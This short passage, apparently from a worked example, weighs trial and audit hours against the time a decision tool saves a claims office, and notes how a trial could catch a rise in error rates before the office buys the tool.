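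The trial in step 3 takes about 430 hours, and the audits in step 6 take about 50 hours per 1,000 claims. The tool saves 333 hours of decision time per 1,000 claims, so the office would have to process about 1,500 claims to make up the hours spent on the trial, even before counting the time for step 5. It would make up those hours only if the trial found no significant rise in errors. If errors rose from 5% to 8%, as in the original example, the trial would probably detect the rise, and the office could avoid buying a tool that takes more time than it saves and leaves more claimants with wrong decisions.
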